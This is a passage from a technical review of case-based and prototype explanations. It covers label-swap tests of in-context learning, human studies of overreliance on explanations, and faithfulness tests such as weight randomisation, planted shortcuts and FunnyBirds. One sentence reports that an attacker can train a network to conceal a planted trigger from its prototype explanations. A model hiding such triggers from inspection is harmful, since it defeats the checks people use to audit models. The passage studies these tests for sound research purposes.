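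With the best encoders, the ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 0.70 for misogyny and the prototype version 0.65. Thakur and colleagues also inspected the retrieved memes. For a meme about women and kitchens, they found those retrieved for the ordinary classifier more relevant, although that classifier did not use them to decide. When it used only the text, it labelled the meme correctly, but none of the retrieved memes was about women in the kitchen. Thakur and colleagues warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and that some memes that look relevant are not really similar.

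The training memes carried annotations such as "stereotype" and "objectification". These help a moderator see what kind of misogyny a stored meme contains, but a shared annotation doesn't show that the program connected two memes through the stereotype. It might have connected them because they contain the same cartoon character.

### Language models with labelled examples

A large language model can also classify by cases when a user puts a few labelled examples into the prompt, adds a new text, and asks for its label. This is called *in-context learning*. The user can see the examples, but not whether the model compares the new text with them. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the labels by changing them, leaving the texts alone, and checking whether the answer changes.

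Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on prompts with 16 labelled examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples still helped, but mostly by showing the models which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. A user who took the labelled examples to be the model's reasons would usually have been mistaken.

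But Min and colleagues picked their examples at random, whereas a case-based classifier selects examples similar to the text it is classifying. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when the examples resembled the new text, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all the datasets tested.

Random labels are also a mild change, because with two classes about half remain correct. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reversed every label instead. With eight examples, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. Accuracy would have stayed high if the model had ignored the labels, and fallen close to zero if it had followed them consistently. The model apparently combined the examples with what it had already learned about the words "positive" and "negative".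 Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which much larger models could learn to follow reversed labels.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight examples in the prompt the same wrong label. In a task that required telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, every example was labeled "cat" and the new text described a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters were at most 12% accurate, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples included both labels. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models put much of their probability on the nonsense words and almost none on "dog". Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the prompt as a list of permitted answers. This would also explain why random labels do so little harm, since they usually leave the correct answer on the list.

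In these experiments, the labels strongly influenced the answer, but not through a comparison of cases. A probe of one model's middle layers recovered the correct answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt.

The text of the examples also matters. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting examples while keeping them correct could substantially reduce accuracy, especially in smaller models. A correct and sensible case may therefore influence the answer in ways a reader wouldn't expect.

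The closest test of case-based classification is *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They retrieved the training texts most similar to each new text and swapped two labels among them, such as "protest" and "rally". They then counted how often a model that had previously given a new text one of those labels switched to the other. Some prompts also included the original category definitions, which contradicted the swapped labels.

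| Texts | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with definitions | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | Llama-3.3-70B, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| News of US protests | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

The retrieved cases clearly helped to determine many of these answers. Mishra and colleagues also took a simple vote among the same examples, without a language model. The vote achieved 75% of the improvement that retrieval gave Mistral-7B on the manifestos, and 93% on the reports of violence. On those tasks, the language model behaved much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the retrieved examples are a fairly good guide to its answers.

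The definitions come closest to written reasons, and their influence varied widely. They kept the larger model from following most of the swapped labels on manifestos but had little effect on the reports of violence. In a separate test without examples, Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to the wrong label. Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for only 3% to 13% of the texts and more often gave the originally correct label. A user who saw a definition beside the answer could easily believe the model had applied it. These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may follow definitions more closely.

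Swapping labels shows that the examples matter on average, but not which of them produced a particular answer. For example, Mistral-7B was asked to label a manifesto sentence expressing the Welsh party Plaid Cymru's belief that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. It was given eight similar sentences with six different labels. The correct label, "market regulation", appeared only on the fourth closest sentence. The model answered "economic growth", the label of the closest one, which was about a successful Welsh economy. That sentence looks like the reason for the mistake, but the model might have given the same answer without it because the new sentence also mentions the economy. To find out, someone would have to change that one label and rerun the model.

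## Do people judge and predict better when they are shown cases?

Changing one label and rerunning the model can reveal whether a case mattered to an answer. Finding out whether the case helps the reader takes experiments on people. These experiments measure four different outcomes:

- whether people like or trust the explanation
- whether they make more accurate decisions with it
- whether they notice when the model is wrong
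- whether they can predict what the model will output

Success on one test of an explanation doesn't guarantee success on another. If a model labels 80 of 100 bird photographs correctly, someone who accepts every label makes the right call 80 times but catches none of the 20 errors. A second person, who studies the cases, might catch ten errors but also reject 15 correct labels. That person is better at spotting errors but makes the right call only 75 times. Neither person's score shows whether they enjoyed the pictures or could predict the model's next label.

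Accepting wrong advice is called *overreliance*, and rejecting correct advice is called *underreliance*. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured these errors directly. They argue that asking people how much they trust a system can't replace such measurements, because a person may trust a system that is usually right without being able to tell when it is wrong. The studies tested explanations and other aids. Seven reported that people relied on the AI more appropriately, five reported that people relied on it less appropriately, and six found no clear effect.

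### What people like

People want explanations and will give up some accuracy to get them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. These averages cover explanations that use heat maps as well as those that use cases. People rated their understanding of the method as fair to good, and lowered the rating slightly after learning their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

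People like case-based explanations less when the decision is about a person. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues described automated decisions, such as those on loans and insurance, to people and asked how just the decisions were. People who saw several kinds of explanation judged the decisions less favourably when the explanation was a similar past case. In Dodge and colleagues' 2019 study of rearrest predictions, crowd workers also rated case-based explanations as less fair than other kinds.

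These ratings might reflect good judgement. Many of the case-based explanations in the rearrest study contradicted the prediction or barely supported it, so a reader had reason to be suspicious.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

The preference questions were a small part of HIVE, which mainly measured what people could do with four kinds of explanation. Kim and colleagues recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for 19 studies of 50 people each. Two of the explanations, from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, used cases. The other two were heat maps. Grad-CAM highlighted the regions that mattered most to an ordinary network's answer, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions, showed where that evidence was.

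In the first task, people saw one answer with its explanation and said how confident they were that the answer was correct. In the second, they saw four possible answers, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one. With the heat maps, they also picked the answer they thought the model had predicted. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could rely on their knowledge of birds.

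They also simplified the displays, because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matching patches without most of the technical details. For ProtoTree, participants followed the model's path until two decisions remained, then made those themselves to reach one of four species.

| Bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
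|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer when it was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted the answer when it was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct answer of four, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct answer of four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Picked the model's answer of four, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not tested | not tested |

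With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes or has just been told. People also accepted 55.2% and 64.4% of the wrong answers when the two heat-map methods were used on everyday photographs from ImageNet.

If an explanation helps people spot errors, they should accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The difference in acceptance rates was 19.6 percentage points for ProtoPNet, 18.0 for BagNet, 5.2 for Grad-CAM and 3.2 for ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's cases were at least as useful here as the heat maps, although people who accept more than half of a model's errors are not a reliable check on it. Individuals also differed greatly in how they treated wrong answers, so small differences between methods mean little with 50 people in each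 study.

On the second task, Grad-CAM seems to have done much better than ProtoPNet, scoring 71.2% to 54.5%. But when the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM's heat maps identified the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They identified the model's answer 53.6% of the time. The heat maps apparently helped people identify the model's answer, and therefore helped them find the correct species only when the model was right. ProtoPNet was not given the same test, so it is unknown whether its cases would have helped people more when the model was wrong.

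### People and networks disagree about likeness

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own similarity scores was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated. For ProtoPNet, the relationship was not significant in either of two comparisons. These results from ordinary matches support the doubts that Hoffmann and colleagues raised with altered photographs.

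People could follow a decision tree but couldn't judge the comparisons at ProtoTree's branches, so confusion about trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor results. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly. When the researchers asked them to name the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with, their accuracy was 52.8%, no better than guessing.

Davoodi and colleagues object to several features of HIVE's design:

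- It covered only two part-prototype networks, both on bird photographs.
- It asked for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each level means.
- It drew rectangles around the patches, and these can take in parts of the bird when the network was responding to the background.
- It grouped the prototypes by species and hid their scores, although ProtoPNet uses the scores of all its prototypes to decide.

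They designed their own experiments to avoid these problems. They tested six part-prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. They outlined the area where a prototype responded most strongly instead of using rectangles. People saw two pairs of patches and said whether one pair, both or neither showed similar things.

The networks did no better. People judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar, and only 43.0% for the best network, TesNet. The gap between human and machine similarity therefore doesn't depend on HIVE's rectangles or rating scales. Clear prototypes weren't enough to close the gap. People found 89.6% of ProtoTree's prototypes acceptable by themselves but judged only 35.0% of its matches to be similar.

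Davoodi and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier can label a photograph correctly if the photograph lies closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if nothing in it looks much like that prototype. In one of their tests, TesNet was about 88% accurate on the cats and dogs with a single prototype for each of the seven classes, but its matches looked very dissimilar.

### Predicting the output without seeing the likeness

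In their last experiment, Davoodi and colleagues asked people to predict a network's answer. Each person saw a photograph with the ten prototypes that responded to it most strongly. Each prototype was shown with a number standing for its class and the strength of its response relative to the strongest one. People correctly predicted 96.0% of ProtoPNet's answers and 92.9% of TesNet's.

People could do this without looking at the birds, so it is weaker evidence of simulatability than it seems. If six of the ten prototypes, including the strongest three, have the number 43, the answer is almost certainly 43. The instructions explained that the AI chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. The experiment also left out every photograph for which the network would have given a different answer based on the ten prototypes alone, and these are the decisions that a short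 explanation describes worst.

The 96.0% does show that laypeople can follow the last step of ProtoPNet's calculation. They did much worse with ProtoPool, at 48.8%. Its prototypes belong to several classes, and only 12% of its decisions stayed the same when the researchers kept just the ten strongest prototypes.

This result and the 40.4% for similarity show that people can add up the evidence in a case-based explanation but often can't see why the network counted a patch as evidence. They can therefore predict the label once they have the network's scores. To predict it from a new photograph alone, they would need to know what the network treats as similar.

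*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola et al., 2026) tested something closer to this knowledge. Its method assigns each image patch to exactly one learned prototype. The study showed 120 people the patches that activated a prototype most strongly, then asked which of four regions in a new image corresponded to that prototype. People were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a method that names its concepts in words. Guessing would have given 25%.

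The researchers took random test images and chose prototypes from the four that mattered most to each prediction, so the results don't depend on a few attractive examples. People also rated DisParQ's prototypes as more consistent than the others. But the task covers only one step of a decision. Someone may learn that a prototype responds to wheels without knowing whether the wheels or the bonnet will determine the model's prediction.

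Tomczyk and colleagues did ask about the final answer in their pilot study of IsoPartFormer, the network that encodes each part of a bird in isolation. They followed HIVE's approach with 33 people.

| What people did | IsoPartFormer | ProtoViT | Grad-CAM | PDiscoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the model's answer | 51.5% | 46.5% | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Picked the true class of four | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 25.3% |
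| Picked the true class, model right | 57.1% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 30.0% |

IsoPartFormer came first on every measure, and its explanations led to the clearest difference in confidence between people's right and wrong answers. However, Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The percentages in the first two rows all fit 99 answers per method, or three from each person. If that is correct, people predicted the model correctly only five more times with IsoPartFormer than with ProtoViT.

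This matters because IsoPartFormer's claimed contributions almost perfectly predicted the effect of removing a part, while ProtoViT's hardly did at all. If more faithful explanations made a model much easier to predict, we would expect people to predict IsoPartFormer much more accurately. The pilot found no such gap, though it is too small to rule one out. With both networks, people also did worse overall than on the answers the model got right, so the model's errors remained hard to predict.

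### Showing the rival classes

Many displays of cases contain only examples that support the answer. In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Both kinds persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Only the rules improved people's understanding of the system, and only slightly.

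Examples from a single class are especially misleading when the classes look alike. Caspian terns, for example, resemble several other terns. If a network wrongly labels a photograph "Caspian tern" and displays the most similar Caspian terns from its training set, they will match the photograph well, but so would the nearest examples of another tern species. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people who saw only examples of the predicted species accepted 81.5% of the wrong labels on CUB.

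Nguyen and colleagues showed people the nearest training image from each of the network's most probable classes, rather than several images of the predicted class. In a study with 60 people deciding whether to accept the network's label for a bird, those who saw one image from each of five species were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for those who saw five images of the predicted species. The first group did better because they accepted fewer wrong labels.

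Examples of the rival species help because the viewer has to decide which of two terns the bird resembles more. A viewer who sees only Caspian terns can tell that the bird looks like one, but can't compare it with the other species. The tax lawyer in Leake's example also had to compare cases, to show that the favourable ones were more relevant than the unfavourable ones.

The researchers used the same idea to correct the network itself. They trained a second network, a comparator, to judge whether two images show the same class, and multiplied its score by the original network's probability for each likely class:

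$$\text{new score}(k) = C_k(x) \times S(x, \mathrm{nn}_k)$$

Here *C<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the original probability of class *k* for image *x*, nn<sub>*k*</sub> is the nearest training image of that class, and *S* is the comparator's score between 0 and 1. For example, the network might give a photograph a probability of 0.50 for Caspian tern and 0.40 for elegant tern. If the comparator scores the nearest Caspian tern 0.3 and the nearest elegant tern 0.9, the new scores are 0.15 and 0.36, and the label changes to elegant tern. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of the best network from 85.8% to 88.6%.

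The neighbours help determine the label in the corrected system, but in the study with people, the original network had already chosen its label, and people could use the neighbours only to check it.

Showing people which regions of the images match may also help. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents classifiers that match regions of a new image with regions of stored images, then use the matches to decide. In a large study with photographs from ImageNet and CUB, these matches helped people reject wrong answers more accurately than any other explanation tested, including whole-image neighbours. People and the AI together were also more accurate than either alone, which is called *complementary performance*.

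In 2023, Eoin Kenny and colleagues reported a similar benefit from highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network and linking each part to a training example. For ambiguous images, this made people's sense of whether the network was right more accurate, while the same examples without highlights did not. The researchers measured how correct an answer felt, so their study doesn't establish that people would make better decisions.

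### Cases that reveal the model's mistakes

A case can also show that a model got a similar case wrong before. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes from tables of personal data, and occupations from short biographies. Some of the AI's predictions came with a score for how much each feature had contributed, and others came with two similar training examples, each with the AI's prediction and the true label.

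The feature scores didn't improve people's decisions and made them accept more wrong predictions. The examples reduced overreliance, and people using them did better than people alone or the AI alone. From what people said, the researchers identified three reasons for overruling the AI: a strong opinion about the answer, a belief that the AI was using the wrong features, and a sense that it was working beyond its limits. Seeing that the AI had got the incomes of two similar people wrong warned people directly that it might be beyond its limits. The examples also interfered less with people's own reasoning than the feature scores did.

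A ProtoPNet display contains no such warning, because it shows the stored label but not whether the network would have classified that photograph correctly. This difference may explain part of the good result, and so may the participants' background, since most had graduate degrees and often worked with machine learning. Thinking aloud probably also made them consider the examples more carefully. Neither classifier used cases to decide, so the examples could show where it had been right or wrong, but not how it decided. In an earlier study that Chen, Liao and colleagues cite, examples did worse than feature scores at helping people rely on an AI appropriately.

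In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested prototypes for a program that drives a simulated car. Their network chooses an action by comparing the current scene with a typical scene for each action, such as braking or turning left. One group of 25 people saw these typical scenes. Another 25 learned only that the car had trained on millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations.

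The groups gave similar ratings to ten ordinary situations, where the car drove safely. In ten others, with new types of road and red obstacles, the car failed. The group that saw prototypes rated these situations as less safe than the other group did, and its ratings were more accurate.

The prototypes may have helped simply by showing what ordinary roads look like. The car failed in every unfamiliar scene in the test, so a person needed only to notice that the red obstacle appeared in none of the pictures. That is a useful warning for a safety driver, but it requires no understanding of how the car chooses to brake. Ordinary scenes that the program didn't use might have worked as well, but the study had no group that was shown such scenes.

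Evidence from professionals is scarcer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The physicians and medical students rated prototypes of electrocardiograms, but nobody measured whether their diagnoses improved. Alina Barnett, Zhicheng Guo and colleagues measured accuracy in a 2024 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings of brain activity from intensive care patients, once by themselves and once with a prototype network that displayed similar recordings. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the network.

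This is a large gain on an important task, and it shows that a case-based network can be a good assistant. However, the study compared help from the network only with no help. The professionals received the network's answer as well as the cases, and they might have improved as much with the answer alone.

### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what people had to do, what the researchers compared the cases with, and whether people could see examples of other classes.

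| Study | Task | Cases compared with | Rival classes visible | Result for cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one answer | Accept or reject | Guessing | No | Accepted over half of the errors |
| Davoodi and colleagues | Predict the model | Other prototype networks | Yes, as numbers | Very good for most networks |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Accept or reject | Cases from one class | Yes | Better by 10 points |
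| Chen, Liao and colleagues | Decide | No AI, and feature scores | Where the neighbours differed | Better than both |
| Vamshi and Yang | Foresee failures | No pictures | Yes, one per action | More alert in strange scenes |

People can easily predict a model's output from labelled, scored cases, because the cases point to that output. Catching the model's errors is harder, because when the model is wrong, the cases usually support the same wrong answer. With the propaganda classifier PROTOTEX, people did far better than they did alone when the model was right and far worse when it was wrong. Showing such cases raises people's average accuracy if the model is good, but people who can't recognise its errors will repeat them.

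How much of a gain can be attributed to the cases depends on the comparison group. Comparing doctors who have assistance with doctors who don't measures the effect of the whole system. Nguyen and colleagues compared two sets of examples, which isolates the effect of choosing examples differently, but not the effect of having examples at all. Including a group that sees only the model's answer would make it possible to measure that second effect. The skin-lesion experiment on analogies included such a group, and that group's overall accuracy was about the same as the other groups'.

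Seeing competing answers helps people doubt a wrong one, though not always enough. People choosing among four sets of ProtoPNet's matches could also see competing answers, but they still missed the correct species in almost half of the trials in which the network had found it. They had no scores and had to judge the similarity by eye.

### Can language models stand in for participants?

Experiments on people take time, so researchers have begun to test whether language models could answer in place of participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five published studies of explanations and gave them to 14 models that can read text and images. They checked whether the models would rank the explanations by usefulness in the same order as people did, but didn't expect the models to match people's scores.

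The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. One of the five was the income task from the think-aloud study, in which people did best with similar examples, next best without AI and worst with feature scores. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly, and the average correlation for this task was 0.67.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the income task compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways. One of these orders has a correlation of 1 with the human order, two have 0.5, two have −0.5 and one has −1, so a model that ordered the conditions at random would get a positive correlation half the time. Nine of the models scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. Still, all 14 correlations were positive, which would be very unlikely if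 every model had answered independently at random.

One failure was on the biographies, where the models were already so accurate without help that explanations could barely improve their accuracy. More capable models will have this problem more often. Another failure was on a study in which 70 healthcare professionals had used dashboards to improve a model, where Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both had correlations of −0.50 with the human order.

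Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement user tests, not replace them. Prototype networks call for further caution because none of the five studies involved comparing image patches. A language model processes images through its own encoder, so it might rate two patches as similar because of compression traces that no person would notice, and so approve an explanation that a person couldn't use.

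Language models could help find confusing instructions or discard weak designs before a study begins. This may save little money, since Kim and colleagues paid about $70 for one of their studies with 50 people. They say the real obstacles are the time, effort and expertise needed to design a good experiment.

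## Which tests would separate transparent reasoning from a story told afterwards?

An explanation can help people and still be false. The network that recognises gulls by the sea behind them could be paired with a separate program that displays each bird's bill beside the bill of a stored gull. People may do well with this display, although the bills play no part in the network's decision. To detect this, a tester has to alter the cases, the weights, the training data or the picture, or hide the label and have people predict it. Six tests do this, but each misses some false explanations.

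### Recomputing the output from the displayed cases

The simplest test uses only what the user can see. The tester takes the displayed cases with their similarity scores and weights, repeats the last step of the calculation, and checks whether the result matches the network's label. A network that decides by those cases passes, but the gull program fails because its network gives bills no weight, so there are no weighted scores to add up.

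Many real case-based networks would also do badly, because they display only a few of the cases they use. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three or four prototypes typically displayed often contribute less than half of the final score. On one set of artificial birds, ProtoViT used an average of 504 prototypes per prediction. Turbé and colleagues recommend printing on every explanation the share of the score that the displayed prototypes contribute.

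The displayed cases can account for most of the winning score without being enough to produce the same label. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph 20 for clay-colored sparrow and 19 for Brewer's sparrow, and the displayed cases account for 18 of the 20 points and all of the 19. They cover 90% of the winning score, but using them alone, the classifier would label the bird a Brewer's sparrow.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cases an explanation leaves out can matter. Its network was 87.76% accurate on CUB with all 3,000 prototypes. Keeping only the ten prototypes with the largest weights for each species reduced accuracy to 67.21%, so at least a fifth of its predictions must have changed. Further training with about ten per species raised it to 86.07%. A short explanation can therefore be complete, but the designer may have to train the network to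 decide from a few cases.

Two papers use weaker versions of this test. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which uses artificial medical images with known attributes, computes the diagnosis directly from the selected prototypes and measures how often it is correct. A stricter test would check whether that diagnosis matches the network's own, even when the network is wrong. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) runs the prototype through the model and checks that the output is the same as for the input. The gull program would pass this check, because almost any typical photograph of a gull gets the label "gull".

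Recomputation can't test the encoder, because it starts from similarity scores the encoder has already determined. The version of ProtoViT that recognised birds by car parts would therefore pass this test.

### Removing or swapping a case

The tester can also delete a displayed case and check whether the output changes as the display implies. If a sparrow-head prototype contributes 3.9 points to a ProtoPNet score, deleting it should lower the score by 3.9. Deleting a stored bill from the gull program changes the display but not the network's output.

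Deleting a case adds little to recomputation when the score is a plain sum. It is more informative for a vote among neighbours, where another case replaces the deleted one. Suppose ten neighbours vote 6 to 4 for "gull" over "tern" and the tester deletes one of the six gulls. If the eleventh neighbour is a gull, the vote stays at 6 to 4, and if it is a tern, the vote is tied. A user who sees only ten neighbours can't predict the result.

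Deleting an important case can make it look unimportant. If a model has three nearly identical prototypes of a species' head, removing one may leave the label unchanged even though the head determined it. Removing similar cases together reduces this problem.

Swapping cases tests whether the network's similarity scores agree with people's judgments. The tester replaces a sparrow's head with another head that people consider equivalent, and then with a wing. If the two agree, the first swap should barely affect the score and the second should lower it sharply. The people who choose the replacements should not know the network's scores. A network could still pass for the wrong reason if the two heads also share something less obvious, such as the lighting.

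### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps explain what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that explains what the network learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when they randomized the later layers. Adebayo and colleagues also noted that some heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

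To apply this test to cases, the tester must re-encode the stored cases with the randomised encoder, because comparing new vectors with old ones would scramble the display for a trivial reason. The tester must also request explanations for the same class before and after randomisation. The gull program shows gulls when the network outputs "gull" and crows when it outputs "crow", so its display could change merely because the label did. If the tester requests the display for "gull" both times, the same bills appear and the program fails the test.

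Tomczyk and colleagues report that IsoPartFormer passes a randomisation test. But passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, since a program that picked cases at random, using the weights as the seed, would also pass.

### Planting a shortcut

If testers create the fault themselves, they know what a true explanation should reveal. They add a mark to the training photographs of one class, then remove it from test photographs to confirm that accuracy falls. They then show the explanations to people who don't know about the mark. If the model is transparent, these people should be able to identify the mark from the cases. The gull program would fail this test because it would keep showing bills instead of the mark.

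The results so far depend largely on whether people can see the mark. ProtoPNet's prototypes showed the coloured squares, but when networks relied on JPEG compression, they showed ordinary birds. Baniecki and Biecek found that a trigger planted in photographs of skin lesions could appear in one of PIP-Net's prototypes, but an attacker could train the network to conceal it.

Adebayo and colleagues used planted marks to test three kinds of explanation in a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One kind ranked training examples by their influence. The explanations were ineffective when people didn't know which mark to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heat maps also wrongly suggested that models relied on the marks. The test therefore needs a clean network as a control, so that reviewers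 don't get credit for suspecting every network.

A display that exposes one shortcut, such as a coloured square, may still fail to reveal another, such as the traces of a particular hospital scanner.

### Birds with removable parts

Painting over the bill in a real photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of bill, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so an image of a bird without a bill resembles some of the training images.

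They score explanations on three properties, each from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness* is high if the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the label, removing them changes it, and the explanation doesn't mark irrelevant parts.
- *Correctness* compares the importance the explanation gives each part with the drop in the class score when that part is removed.
- *Contrastivity* compares explanations for two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture. Each species' shared parts should count for more in its own explanation than in the other one.

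If ρ<sub>*n*</sub> is the rank correlation between stated importance and actual drop for photograph *n*, then

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Suppose an explanation ranks the parts as bill, wings, tail, feet and eyes, but removing the tail lowers the score more than removing the wings. Because only these two are in the wrong order, ρ is 0.9 and correctness for that photograph is 0.95. Random importance values would average 0.5. Random explanations would also average 0.5 for contrastivity, while a program that pointed to the same parts for every class would score 0.

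Most of ProtoPNet's low correctness score in Hesse and colleagues' original evaluation came from a programming error. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) reports that fixing it raised correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56. Using the network's similarity maps instead of boxes raised both scores further. Hesse and colleagues had suggested, plausibly, that the original scores were low because ProtoPNet's similarities made little sense to people and its boxes located parts badly.

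The table includes ST-ProtoPNet, a later variant of ProtoPNet, and ProtoFM, the network that Turbé and colleagues propose.

| Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, boxes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| ProtoPNet, similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
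| SIC | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The correction overturns some published comparisons. Wolf and colleagues compare SIC's correctness score of 0.72 with the faulty 0.24 for ProtoPNet, but ProtoPNet's corrected score is slightly higher than SIC's. Janusz and colleagues report that ProtoQuant averages 0.73 over the three properties and ProtoPNet averages 0.48, but the corrected ProtoPNet average is about 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with similarity maps.

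Small differences in the table mean little, because the scores come from several teams that converted prototypes into part importance in different ways. Case-based models showed no clear advantage over heat maps. Grad-CAM, applied to an ordinary VGG16 network, scored 0.91, 0.75 and 0.93 on the three properties.

PIP-Net's contrastivity score of 0.00 is worse than guessing. Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes often miss the features that distinguish the classes. Ties, which count as failures, may also contribute, because PIP-Net used only about two prototypes per image and its explanations for species it didn't predict may often have been empty.

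The test measures each part's importance as if the parts contributed independently. If a bill and a tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one changes little, and both look unimportant. The test shows which parts matter, but not whether the network responds to a part's shape, its colour or something less visible. Good scores on artificial birds don't guarantee that the same design will give good explanations on photographs.

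### Predicting the output, with a placebo

Tests can show whether an explanation gives people usable information about the network. In one version, people see a new image with its explanation and predict the hidden label. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter version from work by Thomas Fel and colleagues. People first study examples of the network's predictions and explanations, then predict its output for new images without explanations. If the explanations reveal how the network decides, people should predict better after seeing them, including when the network is wrong.

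However, almost any explanation may improve people's answers or their confidence. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard a real one, and 93% if the reason was only that the person had to make copies. In a 2019 study of 30 people by Malin Eiband and colleagues, empty explanations for a program's food recommendations produced about as much trust as real ones.

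Cases carry an additional risk because they also teach people what a class looks like. Someone who sees five photographs of terns learns about terns, even if the network never used those photographs. A good placebo therefore shows random cases from the same class, with the same layout and number of pictures and similar boxes around the patches. Comparing the placebo with no cases measures the benefit of seeing the class at all, and comparing the real explanation with the placebo measures the benefit of seeing the cases the network used.

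Few studies of case-based explanations compare the network's own examples with random ones. Das and colleagues did so for PROTOTEX, and when people made a prediction, the network's examples had no advantage over random ones. Borycki and colleagues compared ProDG's explanations with explanations from random classes. Random cases of the predicted class would have been a harder test, because people can easily reject a picture of the wrong kind of object.

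A false explanation can pass this test if it still helps people predict the network's output. If a network recognizes gulls by the sea behind them, and most gulls stand in front of the sea, a person who believes that the network looks at bills will usually predict its output correctly. An explanation may also fail the test because it is too complicated to use, even though it is true.

### Why one pass doesn't guarantee another

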